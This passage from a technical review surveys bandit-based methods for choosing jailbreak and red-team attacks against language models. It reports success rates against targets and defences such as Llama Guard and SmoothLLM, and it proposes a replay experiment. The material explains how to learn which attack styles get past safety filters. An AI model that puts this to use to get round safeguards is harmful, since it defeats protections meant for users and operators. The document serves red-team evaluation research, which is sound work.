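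The method assumes that the new target's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. In one test, starting from unsuitable models multiplied the error by up to 100. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other test sets, uses only those in the target's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three models.

A theorem bounds the error caused by learning the starting beliefs from a limited number of models. The bound is useful only when there are many more earlier models than prompts. The experiments used 16 models in all and at least 700 prompts per test set. With 15 earlier models, 700 prompts and 7 runs, at 95% confidence, the bound is over 600 times the relevant standard deviation, although the true error can't exceed 1. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer who saves many versions of a model during training could have enough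 models.

### Mapping the failures

Huang and colleagues criticise BRT for searching for the highest scores and then relying on a word-overlap penalty to force variety. ProEval tries to map the whole region of inputs on which the target fails. If $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the current estimate and standard deviation for prompt $x$, the prompt is eligible when

$$\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge \lambda,$$

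where $\lambda$ is now the threshold for a failure, and $\beta$ controls how sure the evaluator must be. With $\beta = 0$, a prompt needs at least an even chance of reaching the threshold. Among the eligible prompts, ProEval runs the one with the largest variance. With a threshold of 0.5, it would choose a prompt with an estimate of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3 over one with an estimate of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, because it can already be fairly sure about the second.

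The criticism is only partly fair. BRT does give more credit to higher scores, but a new prompt can earn credit without beating the worst past failure, and the determinant step already favours prompts that would reveal something new. ProEval's main experiments don't include BRT, so they can't show which rule works better. They tested the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash with two kinds of reasoning question, and no safety prompts:

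| Method | Failure rate, yes-or-no questions | Failure rate, maths questions | Embedding diversity of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a pool | 17.3% | 7.0% | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| ProEval, choosing from a pool | 48.0% | 30.0% | 0.71 and 0.70 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% | 0.57 and 0.78 |
| ProEval, new questions by topic | 26.0% | 31.3% | 1.00 and 0.95 |

On a fixed pool, ProEval found about three to four times as many failures as random choice, but they were less varied, a problem that mapping the region was supposed to solve. The more varied results came from a version where a language model writes new questions and an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the topic. This version did much better than unguided writing on maths but found slightly fewer failures on the yes-or-no questions, where a version with tuned embeddings found slightly more (33.0%).

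### Learning which combinations work

A library can also be too large because its probes are combinations of parts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* starts from 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics that other researchers had collected. A language model writes each attack from an instruction that pairs one query with one tactic. There are about 672 million pairs, so an evaluation of 10,000 trials can test only about one in 67,000.

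The method represents each query and each tactic by an embedding reduced to ten numbers. A small neural network with 2,201 weights takes the 20 numbers for a pair and predicts whether the attack will succeed. The network can learn that a tactic works only with certain subjects, which a linear model of the separate features can't do.

The selection rule is a form of Thompson sampling. In each trial, the method picks 500 random pairs, draws a score for each from a bell curve centered on the network's prediction, and runs the pair with the highest score. The curve is wider for pairs unlike those already tried. After a success, the method removes that exact pair from later trials, so it has to apply what it learned to new pairs. It runs one pair at a time, so it doesn't need a rule for choosing which pairs to batch together.

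The baseline is WildTeaming, which combines queries and tactics at random. The paper tests a "subtle" version that explores more and an "aggressive" version that concentrates on what has worked. For each of three targets, the table gives the number of successes in 10,000 trials and, in brackets, the number of distinct queries among them:

| Target | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
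| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice but only 1.2 times as many distinct queries. The subtle version had fewer successes and more distinct queries than the aggressive one on every target. Its successful attacks were about as varied as random ones, with an average embedding similarity of about 0.27, against about 0.35 for the aggressive version. The aggressive version would therefore score higher on the additive count, but an evaluator who treats each query as a failure type would prefer the subtle one. With three tactics per instruction instead of one, an aggressive version found 3,663 distinct queries on Mistral-7B, more than either version found with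 one tactic.

Some of what the network learned was specific to the target model. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25% of trials on Llama-3-70B without further training. Random choice succeeded in 9%, and the aggressive version trained on Llama-3-70B itself succeeded in 45%. In the other direction, the version trained on Llama-3-70B succeeded in 56% of trials on Mistral-7B, almost the same as the 57% reached after training on Mistral-7B itself.

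The method also learned faster and had more successes with an embedding trained to place similar sentences close together than with one from BERT, an older language model without that training.

The paper also reports success on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best competitor, had 97.6% and 67.2%, but those figures come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. A request counts as a success if any of up to 150 attempts works, so a method whose attempts each had an independent 3% chance of working would succeed on about 99% of requests.

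### When similar probes get opposite verdicts

All these methods assume that probes with similar features behave similarly. BRT's results show that this assumption can fail. The version that edits prompts found many cases where changing at most three words of a prompt turned a harmless response into an offensive one. It still had a high success rate, but it wasn't compared with a method that edits prompts at random, so the tests don't show how much the model of similarity helped it choose the edits.

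A Gaussian process can fit opposite verdicts on near-identical prompts in two ways. It can treat the difference as noise and predict roughly the average for both. Or it can shorten the distance over which scores are modeled as similar, so that each verdict has less influence on predictions for other prompts.

Suppose half the probes in a family of near-copies cause a failure 90% of the time and the other half 10%, but all of them have the same features. Every probe in a second family causes a failure 60% of the time. A model that relies only on features estimates a failure probability of 0.5 for the first family and 0.6 for the second, so the evaluator settles on the second and finds, on average, 0.3 fewer failures per run than it would with a good probe from the first. More runs make both estimates more accurate but don't correct the choice.

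Switching to a more flexible model may not help. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* describes SquareCB, an algorithm that works with any model a regression method can fit, including neural networks. It usually runs the option with the highest prediction, and tries each other option with a probability that falls as its predicted shortfall grows. With $A$ options and a total squared prediction error of $E$ over $T$ rounds, its regret is of order

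$$\sqrt{A\,T\,E}.$$

SquareCB.Comb (2026) adapts the approach to batches, where treating every possible batch as a separate option would make $A$ enormous. The usual guarantee requires the model class to contain the true function, so that $E$ grows slowly. If no model in the class distinguishes the good near-copies from the bad, $E$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and the regret bound then does too.

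The evaluator can protect against this by giving each probe its own adjustment on top of the part it shares with similar probes. In the example, the members of the first family differ from their average by 0.4, so the adjustment has a variance of 0.16, and the noise in one verdict has a variance of 0.09. A single verdict then gets a weight of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64. One failure raises a probe's estimate from 0.5 to 0.82, and one harmless response lowers it to 0.18. Untested members stay close to the family average. The drawback is that the evaluator has to run individual probes again, which isn't possible for most probes when the library is much larger than the budget.

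Running a few dozen pairs of nearly identical probes early in an evaluation would show whether similar probes tend to get similar verdicts, as assumed. If the verdicts in these pairs agree barely more often than those in random pairs, the features are of little use for predicting failures.

### Learning from old batches

An evaluator may also have to choose a batch using only a log of batches that someone else chose, without running any more probes first. For this case, *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* lowers the estimates instead of raising them. The evaluator can't correct an overestimate by running the probe again, so it is safer to choose probes that are good even under a pessimistic estimate.

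In the worked example for CUCB, the raised estimates favoured P2 and P4. Subtracting the same margins gives lower estimates of 0.77 for P1 and 0.69 for P4 on type 1, and 0.69 for P2 on type 2. P1 and P2 then have the highest coverage, 1.46, and they are the best pair.

For this to work, the log must contain enough runs of each probe in the best batch, though the probes need not have been run together. A probe that the earlier evaluator dropped after a few harmless runs keeps a low estimate, however good it is. The log must also come from the current target, because the margins don't account for changes such as a new filter.

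## How much adaptive selection has gained in experiments

The simplest way to use old results is to rank the probes by past success and never change the order. An adaptive method is worth the extra work only if it beats this fixed ranking. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares the two on its library of 30 attacks. The historical success rates come from 50 harmful requests, and both methods are tested on JailbreakBench, a separate public set of 100 requests. For each request, the evaluator puts the attacks in order and runs them one at a time until one succeeds or five have failed.

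### When past results go stale

The study tests four ways of ordering the attacks:

- **Fixed ranking** sorts them by historical success rate.
- **Language-model ranking** asks GPT-4o for a new order for each request, based on the historical rates and short descriptions of the attacks and the target.
- **Thompson sampling** draws a value from a Beta belief about each attack before every request and sorts by the draws. An attack with historical rate $p$ starts at Beta($5p+1$, $5(1-p)+1$), so its history counts as five runs.
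- **The combination** starts from the language model's order and adjusts it using results on earlier requests.

The table gives the percentage of requests on which the first attack succeeded, then the percentage on which at least one of up to five attacks succeeded. SmoothLLM is a defence that sends the target slightly altered copies of a prompt and compares the responses. Backtranslation is a defence that tries to reconstruct what the user really wanted.

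| Target | Fixed ranking | Language-model ranking | Thompson sampling | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 44 / 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27.6 / 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 39 / 67 |
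| GPT-5.2 with Llama Guard | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 14 / 34.6 |

Without a defence, no method beats the fixed ranking by more than three points within five attempts. Adding Llama Guard as a defence changes which attacks work, and the fixed ranking's success rate falls from 77% to 19%. The combination reaches 34.6%, a gain of 15.6 points over the fixed ranking. With 100 requests, that gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. Thompson sampling's gain of 6.4 points could easily be chance, and its result varied by 7 points depending on the order of the requests.

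Llama Guard also makes the target harder to attack, so it is unclear how much of the 58-point fall any ordering could recover. One way to find out would be to compare the methods with the best fixed order for the defended target, worked out afterwards from all the results.

On the two easier targets, Thompson sampling does worse than the fixed ranking on the first attempt, by 5.8 and 9.2 points. One likely reason is that it gives little weight to history. Its prior for an attack with a historical success rate of 90% has a standard deviation of 0.14, which would be 0.04 if the evaluator counted all 50 historical runs. When it samples from 30 wide distributions, the highest draw often belongs to a weaker attack.

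But giving past results more weight makes the evaluator slower to notice a new defence. If the defence blocks this attack completely, the estimate falls below 0.2 after 21 failures when past results count as five runs. When all 50 past runs count, it takes 179 failures, more than the 100 requests in the test. An evaluator usually knows whether the target has a new filter, and could give past results much less weight if there is one and full weight otherwise.

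The combination learns more slowly than its results suggest. It gives each attack the score

$$(31 - \text{rank}) + \ln \frac{1 + \text{successes}}{1 + \text{failures}}.$$

An attack loses only 4.6 points after 100 failures and no successes, while neighbouring places in GPT-4o's ranking are one point apart. If GPT-4o returned the same ranking every time and every attack failed, then over 100 requests the evaluator would never try an attack ranked below ninth. In practice the ranking changes with the request, so the evaluator tries a wider range of attacks, but the method still depends heavily on GPT-4o ranking good attacks near the top.

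GPT-4o's rankings also use tokens, whereas Thompson sampling needs none for ranking. On undefended GPT-5.2, the attacks use 2,446 tokens per request with the combination, down from 3,535 with the fixed ranking, but GPT-4o's ranking adds 11,885. About 90% of the ranking's input comes from a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as the others, and all the models have the same token prices, the combination costs about a third more than the fixed ranking. With Llama Guard, the two cost about the same, and the combination succeeds almost twice as often.

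### Starting without past results

The study also repeats the undefended tests without the historical rates, so Thompson sampling starts from uniform priors. Its first attack still succeeds on 40% of requests to GPT-5.2, compared with 43.2% with history. Success within five attempts falls more, from 77.6% to 64%. Results from 100 requests are enough to find one or two good attacks, but not to rank the next few well.

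Thompson sampling also beats the combination on the first attempt against two of the three targets, by 78% to 47% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and by 40% to 32% on GPT-5.2. This is consistent with the weakness of the combination's feedback term, which matters most when there is no history.

The comparison with random order is less informative. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, random order succeeds on 15% of requests at the first attempt and on 72% within three attempts. If the evaluator had shuffled the attacks separately for each request, each position would have had the same average success rate, so three attempts could have succeeded on at most about 45% of requests. The test therefore probably used one random order for all 100 requests, with a strong attack in second or third place. Another shuffle could have given a very different baseline.

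Stopping at the first success also changes what the evaluator learns. Suppose attacks A and B both work on the same half of the requests, and C works on a fifth of the other half. Separate historical tests give A and B success rates of 50% and C a rate of 10%, so the fixed ranking is A, B, C. But B can never succeed after A has failed. If the evaluator keeps A first and learns from the results, B's estimated success rate falls and C moves up to second place, which is the better order. The effect is weaker with Thompson sampling, because random draws sometimes put B first.

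### Counting the same failure many times

A simple rule can also be hard to beat when the evaluator has no past results but knows which failures would be most serious. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this with their 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent built on GPT-4o. They gave each of the 70 tasks an impact score before looking at any results. Tasks that require an irreversible action score 5, those that require other changes to a booking score 3 or 4, and those that require only looking up information score 1. The evaluator runs one trial at a time and earns the task's score for each failure.

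To simulate an evaluation, they shuffled each task's recorded trials and revealed the next one whenever a method chose that task. They repeated this 30 times, using the same shuffles for every method. The table shows each method's total as a percentage of what an evaluator who knew every outcome in advance could have earned:

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
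| Uniform allocation | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Highest impact × failure rate | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

The last method uses 17 features of each task, such as whether it involves a payment, to predict failures on tasks it hasn't tried. With 50 trials, it gains 61 percentage points over uniform allocation. But the impact-times-failure-rate rule, which doesn't sample from beliefs, gains 57 of those points. The rule treats untried tasks as certain to fail, so it tries the high-impact tasks early and returns to the ones that fail. It also chooses a task at random a tenth of the time.

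Thompson sampling without the features does no better than this simple rule at 50 trials. At 100 trials the rule is slightly ahead of both Thompson versions, but at 300 trials they lead it by almost eight points. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute this later lead to the rule's fixed rate of random choices, since Thompson sampling explores less as it learns. They didn't test a rule that sorts tasks by impact and ignores the verdicts, so it is hard to tell how much of the early gain comes from learning rather than from knowing the impacts.

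The score also counts repeated failures of the same task. The reported costs imply that about 44 of the best method's first 50 trials failed, compared with about 22 for uniform allocation. Uniform allocation never repeats a task in 50 trials, so its 22 failures come from 22 different tasks, almost half of the 46 that ever fail in the recordings. The best method's 44 failures could in principle come from just three tasks, because some tasks have as many as 17 recorded trials. These totals therefore don't show which method is better for finding new failures.

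Failures were also common in this experiment, occurring in more than 40% of uniformly chosen trials. When tasks fail that often, one or two trials are enough to identify many good choices. Early trials against a well-defended target would give the evaluator much less information.

All 30 repetitions in the paper's significance tests use the same 824 trials. A small p-value therefore shows that a difference doesn't depend on the order of the trials, but not that it would hold for another agent or set of tasks.

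### A probing stage before the real test

An evaluator can also learn the current target's weaknesses in a separate stage. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) is set in a competition run by Amazon, in which attacking teams tried to make coding assistants produce malicious code or advice. Each team could probe a defender before the scored conversations. Horal and colleagues treated their attack strategies as the arms of a bandit.

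They compared four rules in simulations with seven strategies. Each simulation began with 200 probing conversations, divided equally, followed by 200 in which the rule chose the strategy. *Round robin* keeps dividing the conversations equally. *Epsilon-greedy* picks the strategy with the best record 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. The third rule, UCB, adds a margin for uncertainty to each strategy's success rate, and the fourth is Thompson sampling. The table shows the success rates in the second stage:

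| Target | Round robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.0% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Adaptive choice can gain at most the difference between the success rates of the best strategy and the average one. On Llama and Nova Pro, the average success rate is already around 80%, which leaves little room for improvement. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Thompson sampling more than doubles the success rate. On Llama and Nova Pro, the three adaptive rules differ by no more than chance would produce with 200 conversations each.

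These figures exclude the conversations used for probing. If the success rate during probing was also 29%, Thompson sampling averaged about 50% on Claude over all 400 conversations. That is 21 points above round robin, half the gain in the table.

Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the competition because it performed well on all three targets and kept using a wider range of strategies. The variety comes from very wide margins. Their formula adds

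$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

to the success rate of a strategy with $n_i$ runs out of $n$. After the probing stage this is about 0.85, compared with 0.52 for CUCB's margin at the same point. On Llama, the observed success rates differed by less than 0.4, so the margins had a large effect on the choice. UCB gave no strategy more than 57 of the 200 conversations, while epsilon-greedy gave one of them 147.

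The same margins helped less when the team added a second bandit to choose among ten categories of harm. With so few conversations per category, UCB divided them almost evenly, giving each category between 8.7% and 11.6%. The four rules had success rates between 84% and 87.5%, too close to rank.

The competition results can't isolate the planner's effect because the attacks and the defenders both changed between rounds. In the first tournament, the team used four strategies without a planner and succeeded in 27.83% of conversations. In the second, it used seven strategies with the UCB planner and succeeded in 34.93%. In the third, it added the category planner, but the defenders had improved, and the rate fell to 12.29%.

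### Choosing among attack styles

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025; published at the ACL conference in July 2026) separates the effect of the bandit from the effect of better attacks. The researchers trained a version of a small language model for each of ten attack styles. For each attempt, UCB or epsilon-greedy picks a style, the corresponding model writes a prompt, and a classifier's judgment of the target's response serves as the reward.

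In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, they turned the training and the epsilon-greedy bandit on and off. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded:

| Prompt writer | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| With training | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit adds 12.4 points without the training but only 2.9 with it. On a test set of 104 requests, the second gain is about three requests and could be chance. Training may have made the weaker styles good enough that choosing among them matters less, but one target is too little evidence to be confident of this.

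On GPT-4o, the UCB version of the full system succeeds on 29.8% of requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten, compared with 48.2% and 82.4% for Atoxia, which doesn't adapt its attacks during the test. But the Atoxia figures come from that system's own paper, and a response counts as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues found that such keyword filters can count successes even when no attack is applied, and each additional attempt is another chance for this error. Ziakas and colleagues also report strong results on HarmBench, where a trained classifier judges the responses, but those comparisons don't separate the effect of the bandit from that of the trained writers either.

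They suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a target's weaknesses, but the two bandit rules chose the same style most often on only one of the four targets with reported choices. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy uses its most frequent style in 45.8% of attempts, while UCB uses that style in 7.3%. Epsilon-greedy can settle on whichever style happens to succeed early. To diagnose weaknesses, an evaluator should look at each style's success rate and margin of error, and run every style enough times to make that rate meaningful.

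### A target that changes during the test

All four studies keep the target fixed while a method is learning about it. The scheduling study resets the method's beliefs to their original values for each combination of target and defence. A deployed system could change during an evaluation, for example if its operator adds a filter. A fixed schedule can't respond to such a change, and an adaptive method may respond slowly.

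Standard Thompson sampling gives old and new verdicts equal weight, so it can adapt slowly when weaknesses change, although Horal and colleagues describe it as adapting efficiently. Suppose an attack has succeeded in 80 of 100 runs when a new filter blocks it completely, and the next-best attack still works 40% of the time. The first attack's average success rate will fall below 40% only after about 100 more failures.

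The evaluator can speed this up by discounting old verdicts. If it multiplies an attack's counts of successes and failures by 0.98 before each new run, the record never counts for more than 50 runs. The blocked attack's estimate then falls below 0.4 after about 35 failures. But the estimates stay less certain if nothing changes. At a true rate of 0.8, the standard deviation of the belief never falls much below 0.06, so the evaluator keeps running some weaker attacks.

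Discounting every attack's record after each round, even if the attack didn't run, also makes the evaluator more uncertain again about attacks it has neglected. It will eventually retry them and can then discover whether a change to the target has made an old attack effective.

### What the tested systems leave out

The four studies ask much less of the selection method than the theory in the earlier sections allows:

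| Study | What the method chooses | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* | An order for up to five attacks | At least one success per request |
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | One task | Total impact of failures, including repeats |
| Horal and colleagues | One attack strategy | Success in a conversation |
| Ziakas and colleagues | One attack style | Success of a prompt |

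Taking the highest score is enough for the three methods that make single choices. Sorting by score gives the best list of five in the scheduling study if the attacks succeed independently. None of these experiments needs an approximate selection routine, and none rewards a batch for covering different failure types. Ziakas and colleagues define regret, but they don't prove a bound for their system.

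In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to choose among risk categories and a separate rule to keep the prompts varied, running one probe per round. On every target where they could compare the two, their system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts, but they warn that its failure rates don't estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) also choose one attack at a time, and they borrow from the bandit literature a regret guarantee relative to the best single attack. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* likewise runs one combination at a time.

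Two other methods do choose sets. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) builds a fixed-size set of attacks greedily, each time adding the attack that most raises the set's value. It measures that value directly for each candidate set, so choosing ten attacks from 30 takes 255 measurements. A bandit algorithm would instead estimate the value from the verdicts on single probes. Bayesian Red Teaming, from the previous section, learns from verdicts and runs prompts in batches of ten, but it gets variety from a similarity rule rather than a coverage reward.

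Four searches of arXiv found no red-team study that combines batches, a coverage reward, approximate selection and a regret guarantee, though a wider search might find one. So far, the evidence that these parts work well together comes from theory and from other applications, such as recommending films.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

A replay experiment like the one by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could test the full combination at a reasonable cost. The evaluator would start with a library of 30 probes and about ten failure types, fixed in advance. Some probes must be able to expose several types, because if each exposed only one, greedy selection would always find the best batch and the experiment couldn't measure how much approximation reduces performance.

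The evaluator would run all 30 probes in each of 500 rounds, first without a defence and then behind a filter, and record which types each response exposed. That is 30,000 runs per target. These runs would take about 64 million tokens, based on the average token use per attempt in the scheduling study with and without Llama Guard. Every selection method could then be tested on the same recordings without running the target again.

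Each simulated evaluation would last 200 rounds, with batches of five. There are only 142,506 possible batches, so the evaluator could calculate the average coverage of each directly from the recorded rounds. This would identify the true best batch even if probes tend to fail together, because it doesn't use the product formula, which assumes that probes are independent.

The methods to compare should include strong simple ones:

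- the five probes with the highest past success rates, and a greedy batch based on the same rates, both without any updates;
- a short probing stage, followed by the batch that looks best at the end of it;
- observed failure rates with one place in each batch reserved for a random probe;
- CUCB with full and reduced margins, and Thompson sampling.

Each adaptive method would run once with each of three selection rules, which choose the five highest estimates, choose greedily for coverage, or search exactly for coverage. Comparing the first two would show how much accounting for overlap helps, and comparing the last two would show how much performance is lost by approximating. Running CUCB with full margins and greedy selection would add the missing combination, which has a proven α-regret bound if the probes are independent.

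The evaluator should report both regret and the number of distinct failure types found over the whole evaluation, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Some simulations should switch to the recordings with the filter after 100 rounds to test how each method handles a change.

Repeating the simulation thousands of times makes the averages for one target precise but provides no evidence about other targets. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win on all five targets about 6% of the time, and on all six about 3% of the time. A comparison therefore needs at least six targets for a win on every target to be significant at the usual 5% level.

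The targets should also vary in difficulty. Overlap matters little when failures are rare, so greedy selection for coverage should have its largest advantage on weak targets and almost none on strong ones. If choosing the probes with the highest estimates did as well even on weak targets, an evaluator with a similar library could use that simpler method.
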